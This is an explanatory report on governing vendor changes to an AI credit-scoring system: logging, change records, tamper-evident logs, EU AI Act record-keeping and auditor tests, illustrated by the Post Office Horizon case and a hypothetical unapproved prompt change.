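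In the High Court ruling *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) found that software faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A transaction they inserted would look as though the subpostmaster had entered it. The Post Office's side disputed this until the trial, when Fujitsu's witnesses accepted it.

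People at both companies had discussed such a change years earlier. The Court of Appeal quotes a 2010 note about a fault that affected some 40 branches. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to write a corrected figure into each branch's account. The note warned that this could raise questions of "tampering", and that changing the data without telling the branch could have "moral implications".

Others on the Post Office's side seem not to have known what Fujitsu could do. In legal correspondence published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the writer was unsure whether Fujitsu's "Super User" access could affect branch accounts. The writer also advised against appearing to blame Fujitsu for past statements, because the company might become defensive and harder to get information from. Yet the Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon.

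Fujitsu's records could not have settled the matter. The experts at the trial agreed that anyone with the APPSUP role, one of Fujitsu's most powerful forms of access, could do almost anything. A whole support team had the role for many years, although Fujitsu's internal documents said it shouldn't. Fujitsu kept no logs of such privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off, and the experts found even the later logs of little use as evidence.

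Fraser reports that staff used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once each working day, with very little detail available about why. Fujitsu wrote change records for alterations to branch data, but it wrote a substantial share of them after the change. In many cases the same person raised the record and monitored the change. The judge called the access "effectively unaudited".

A log of this kind would be just as useless to the lender. If it records only that an engineer logged on at 14:02 and off at 14:19, the lender can't tell whether the engineer read an error message or rewrote the bank-statement reader's instructions.

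The judgments don't establish that Fujitsu's remote changes caused each shortfall, and the software faults were enough to make the figures unsafe. Fujitsu's access added a separate problem, because a subpostmaster who suspected an outside change couldn't prove it. Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke in the branches, which was better evidence of what had happened at the counter, but obtaining it took time and money, and the Post Office relied on summary data instead. A lender should therefore receive its logs routinely and at no extra charge, rather than having to request them after a dispute begins.

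The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people in the Hamilton case. Rowe puts the total number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000 (*Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*). The inquiry has not yet published its account of who knew what. Its chair wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months from being ready (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

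### "Eyes off" terms in American government drafts

The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause on AI purchases required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning that contractors' staff could review the data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The contractor had to log and justify each review, keep it to the minimum, and let the government see the log. It also had to give the government tools to keep detailed records of all processing of its data.

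The June proposal replaced this general rule with five technical controls, which Letson and colleagues list. The system had to take in data and produce answers without anyone reviewing the content. Access controls had to prevent staff from viewing the data, and encryption had to make it unreadable to them. Engineers had to be able to run and maintain the system without seeing the content. Audit logs had to track the processing without capturing or displaying the data.

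The June controls protect better against a curious or dishonest engineer, but they make some repairs harder, because an engineer who can't open a bank statement may struggle to learn why the model misread it. The March draft allowed for that case, but the June list doesn't appear to. A lender could combine the two by blocking access by default and letting its own security head release one altered statement for a stated fault.

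A log without data also can't show why the model reached a particular decision. A customer that accepts such logs has to keep the inputs and outputs itself.

Lawfare criticises the June proposal's data terms for leaving their triggers, limits and proof of compliance undefined. Compliance is especially hard to prove because an empty access log could mean that nobody looked at the data or that the system failed to record the access. The lender can ask a vendor engineer to try to open a test application, then check that the system refuses and logs the attempt. The March and June texts are both drafts, so a contractor has to check which terms its own contract contains.

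### A change record for version 4

A good change record lets someone who wasn't involved work out later what changed and undo it. The record below uses invented names and covers the lender's move from version 3 to version 4 of its score. The vendor gave notice on 23 July 2026. The lender raised its threshold to 8.8 percent because version 4 returns scores a tenth higher.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
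| Record | 118, opened 23 July 2026 |
| Version before | score-3.2, configuration code 7f1c |
| Version after | score-4.0, configuration code b29e |
| Layer changed | Model: retrained weights. System: no change to prompts, filters, lists, routing or precision |
| Reason | Vendor retires version 3; version 4 ranks recent applicants better |
| Proposer | R. Okafor, vendor's release manager |
| Approvers | J. Lindqvist, risk head, for the version; P. Shah, credit head, for the threshold; both on 21 September (limited release) and 5 October (full use) |
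| Carried out by | D. Marsh, model owner |
| Test results | Replay of 3,000 past loans: 180 defaults against 198 expected, ratio 0.91; 74 newly refused, of whom 60 repaid; staff found no common cause. Shadow run of 6,000 applications: refusals within limits |
| Threshold | 8 percent with version 3; 8.8 percent with version 4 |
| Start time | 22 September, 06:00 UTC, for one applicant in ten; 6 October, 06:00 UTC, for everyone |
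| Rollback target | score-3.2, code 7f1c, threshold 8 percent; available until 5 December; last tested 1 October |

The configuration code is the one the vendor attaches to every response. Without it, the record could identify only the version name.

For the layer field, the lender can adapt a scheme from Abraham and Bucknall. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including retraining and reduced precision. The system layer covers prompts, filters, retrieval, tools, routing and similar settings. The surface layer covers differences between ways of reaching a model, such as a chatbot and an API. It is worth having the vendor write "no change" against any layer it did not change, because the lender can check that claim.

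The approvers must sign before the start time, and the system should record the time of each signature automatically. A record that someone fills in on Friday for a change made on Tuesday may be accurate, but it can't prove that anyone approved the change beforehand. If approval comes after an emergency change, the person completing the record should state this and give the times of both the change and the approval.

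### Matching three sets of records

The change record describes what the lender intended, so the lender checks what actually happened by comparing its approvals with the vendor's release log and with the model version recorded with each decision.

Its software has to store the score, version name, configuration code, threshold, any correction and time with every decision. Each night, a program groups the day's decisions by code and looks for a release in the vendor's log and an approval that was valid at the time. Both companies should record times in UTC. Otherwise, a vendor in New York and a lender in London will have to investigate changes that appear to be hours apart only because of their time zones.

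Suppose the program produces this result for Thursday, 15 October 2026:

| Code on the decision | Decisions | Vendor's release log | Lender's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| b29e | 112 | Version 4.0 | Record 118 |
| c803 | 88 | No entry | None |

The code changed at 14:10, but the vendor's log has no entry for that day. When the lender asks, the vendor checks its access log and finds that an engineer used the emergency login from 14:02 to 14:19. The engineer rewrote part of the bank-statement reader's prompt in the live system because the reader had been failing on another lender's documents.

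The release log missed this change because it lists only changes made through the release tool. The mismatch also shows that one engineer could write and release a change alone, and that the emergency login had not alerted the lender. If the lender had compared only the release log with its approvals, it would have found no discrepancy, because the change was missing from both.

The lender returns to code b29e and rescores the 88 applications, and three decisions differ. Two people should have received loans, and the lender writes to them. The third received a loan that the approved version would have refused, so the lender watches that account more closely. Without the code, the lender would have had to guess when the change began and rescore far more applications.

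Other mismatches point to different faults. If decisions still carry code 7f1c a week after the full switch, some part of the lender's software is still calling version 3. If an approved code never appears, the change may not have taken effect.

The vendor produces the code, so this comparison can't catch a vendor that alters the model and keeps the old code. The lender's daily test applications are a partial check, since they may show that the scores have changed even if the code hasn't.

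### Making alterations to the log visible

Someone with enough access could edit the release log after a dispute starts. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. Suppose entry 40 records a prompt change at 14:05 and somebody alters the time to 16:05. When the lender recalculates the hashes, those for entry 40 and every later entry will not match the stored ones.

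A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards to make the forgery consistent. The vendor therefore sends the lender the latest hash every evening, and the lender stores it where the vendor can't reach it. A forged log would then end in a different hash from the one the lender holds.

This method would also expose records written days later and backdated, as long as the vendor had already sent a hash for the earlier date. It can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as the prompt change on 15 October, which would have been missing even from an intact chain.

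Ojewale (2026) proposes audit trails for language models, with an emphasis on making tampering detectable. The design is a thin layer that works across different systems, so a company doesn't have to design a new log for each one. It specifies what to log at each stage of a model's life and why. For a lender with several vendors, a common format would make the nightly comparison much easier.

### What the AI Act requires

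Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. For credit scoring, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain or require a record of who approved each change.

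The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26) must each keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk duties.

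When the vendor hosts the score, it may control most of the automatic logs, and Article 26 doesn't oblige the lender to keep logs that the vendor controls. The lender still needs them to explain its decisions, so the contract should require the vendor to send a copy every day.

Six months is also too short for this lender. If it refuses someone on 10 January 2028 and the person complains on 1 September, a log kept only for the minimum period would have been deleted in July. The score predicts default within two years, so the lender can't measure its accuracy until long after the log is deleted. Disputes can last far longer. The people in the Hamilton appeals were convicted between 2003 and 2013, and the court ruled in 2021.

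Data protection law is a reason not to keep everything for decades. Change records contain little personal information beyond staff names, so the lender can keep them for many years. It can delete applicants' bank statements once it has measured the outcome and the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

### What a vendor's assurance report leaves out

Many vendors answer questions about access with an assurance report. Under the international standard ISAE 3402, the vendor describes its system and controls, and an outside auditor tests them and gives an opinion. The report is useful because a vendor with hundreds of customers can't let each of them inspect its offices.

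The supplier largely sets the scope of an ISAE 3402 report. Fujitsu's *ISAE 3402 Master Document* (2014) opens with an assertion by Fujitsu's management about the company's own description of its services to the Post Office. In another such assertion, Fujitsu stated that its controls were "consistently applied as designed". A control can be applied consistently as designed and still be weak. When Fujitsu signed the 2014 assertion, its logs of privileged users still recorded only when they logged on and off.

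The Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, had raised concerns about access three years earlier. According to a summary published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the auditor expected Fujitsu to show evidence of controls over named individuals and commented on the separation between developers and system administrators. Fraser found that the weaknesses were not corrected promptly.

Even when an auditor's letter reports weaknesses, the auditor did not set out to find them all. Ernst & Young's *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) explains that the auditor's review was done to support an opinion on the company's accounts, not primarily to find weaknesses or fraud. A later assurance review, also published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), cited the auditor's report on Fujitsu's controls in Horizon's favour, but acknowledged that the auditor had not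 made its assessment specifically to answer the subpostmasters' allegations.

The customer's own audits can also leave out the vendor's accounts. The Post Office's *Internal Audit Report* on privileged access to a later version of Horizon covered the accounts that the Post Office managed but not those that Fujitsu managed. A lender's auditor should put the vendor's accounts first on the list of accounts to check.

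Sampling limits these reports too. If the vendor made 400 changes in a year and its auditor examined 25 at random, the auditor had about a 94 percent chance of missing a single unapproved change. The report may also exclude upstream suppliers, such as the developer of the language model that reads bank statements. Each report covers a fixed period, so one for the year to June would not include a prompt change made the following October.

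Written procedures are even weaker evidence. Fujitsu's *Post Office Account User Access Guide* (2023) covers privileged access, a break-glass account and regular checks of privileged users. This suggests such controls are practical even for an old, complicated system, but only the access records can show whether staff follow the guide.

### Four tests for the lender's auditor

An auditor can learn more from a few real cases than from a policy document. The auditor should choose the cases, so that nobody can prepare them in advance.

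| Test | Where the auditor starts | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild one past decision | A randomly chosen refusal | Stored records reproduce the score, the refusal and the reason in the letter |
| Trace one change | The vendor's release log | Notice, tests, approval, start time and first affected decision agree |
| Find a change without approval | Configuration codes on decisions, and the vendor's access log | Every code has a valid approval, and every session that changed something has a record |
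| Inspect the last stop and rollback drills | Logs from the drills | Times and names match the drill report, and staff repeated any failed step |

To reconstruct a refusal from 3 November 2026, the auditor retrieves the application, the categories that the bank-statement reader assigned, the score of 9.1 percent and the threshold of 8.8. The auditor then asks for the application to be rescored with version 4, using the stored categories because the language model might sort the same statement differently on a second reading. A new score of 9.1 supports the record. If the vendor has retired version 4, the auditor can check only that 9.1 is above 8.8 and that the letter gives the right reason. The lender should ask the vendor to keep a way to rescore old applications for as long as people can challenge the decisions.

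An auditor checking that changes were approved has to start from the vendor's log, because any change picked from the lender's approvals will have been approved.

The search for unapproved changes should cover every decision, since a computer can compare the codes in minutes. Someone has to read the recording of each access session, so the auditor may only be able to check a sample. If 60 sampled sessions show no unapproved changes, such changes could still occur in up to about 5 percent of sessions. The auditor can also test the search by having the vendor make a harmless unapproved change in a test system and checking whether the next nightly comparison finds it.

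The auditor should check the drill records as they would any other claim. If the report records that the stop took one minute, the decision log should contain no decisions based on the score after that minute. The auditor should also check that the person who restored version 3 still works for the company and still has the login.

Bouzoukas, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that managers should be able to show what changed, who was affected and which controls worked or failed within one business day of a significant change or incident at a supplier. He also wants the company to have a plan for reproducing failures without relying only on the supplier's explanation. The auditor can test the lender by giving it the date of a past incident and timing its response. For 15 October, the lender should be able to identify the changed prompt, the 88 applicants and the three different decisions from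 its own records and the vendor's access log. It should also report that the nightly comparison worked and that the emergency login's alert failed.
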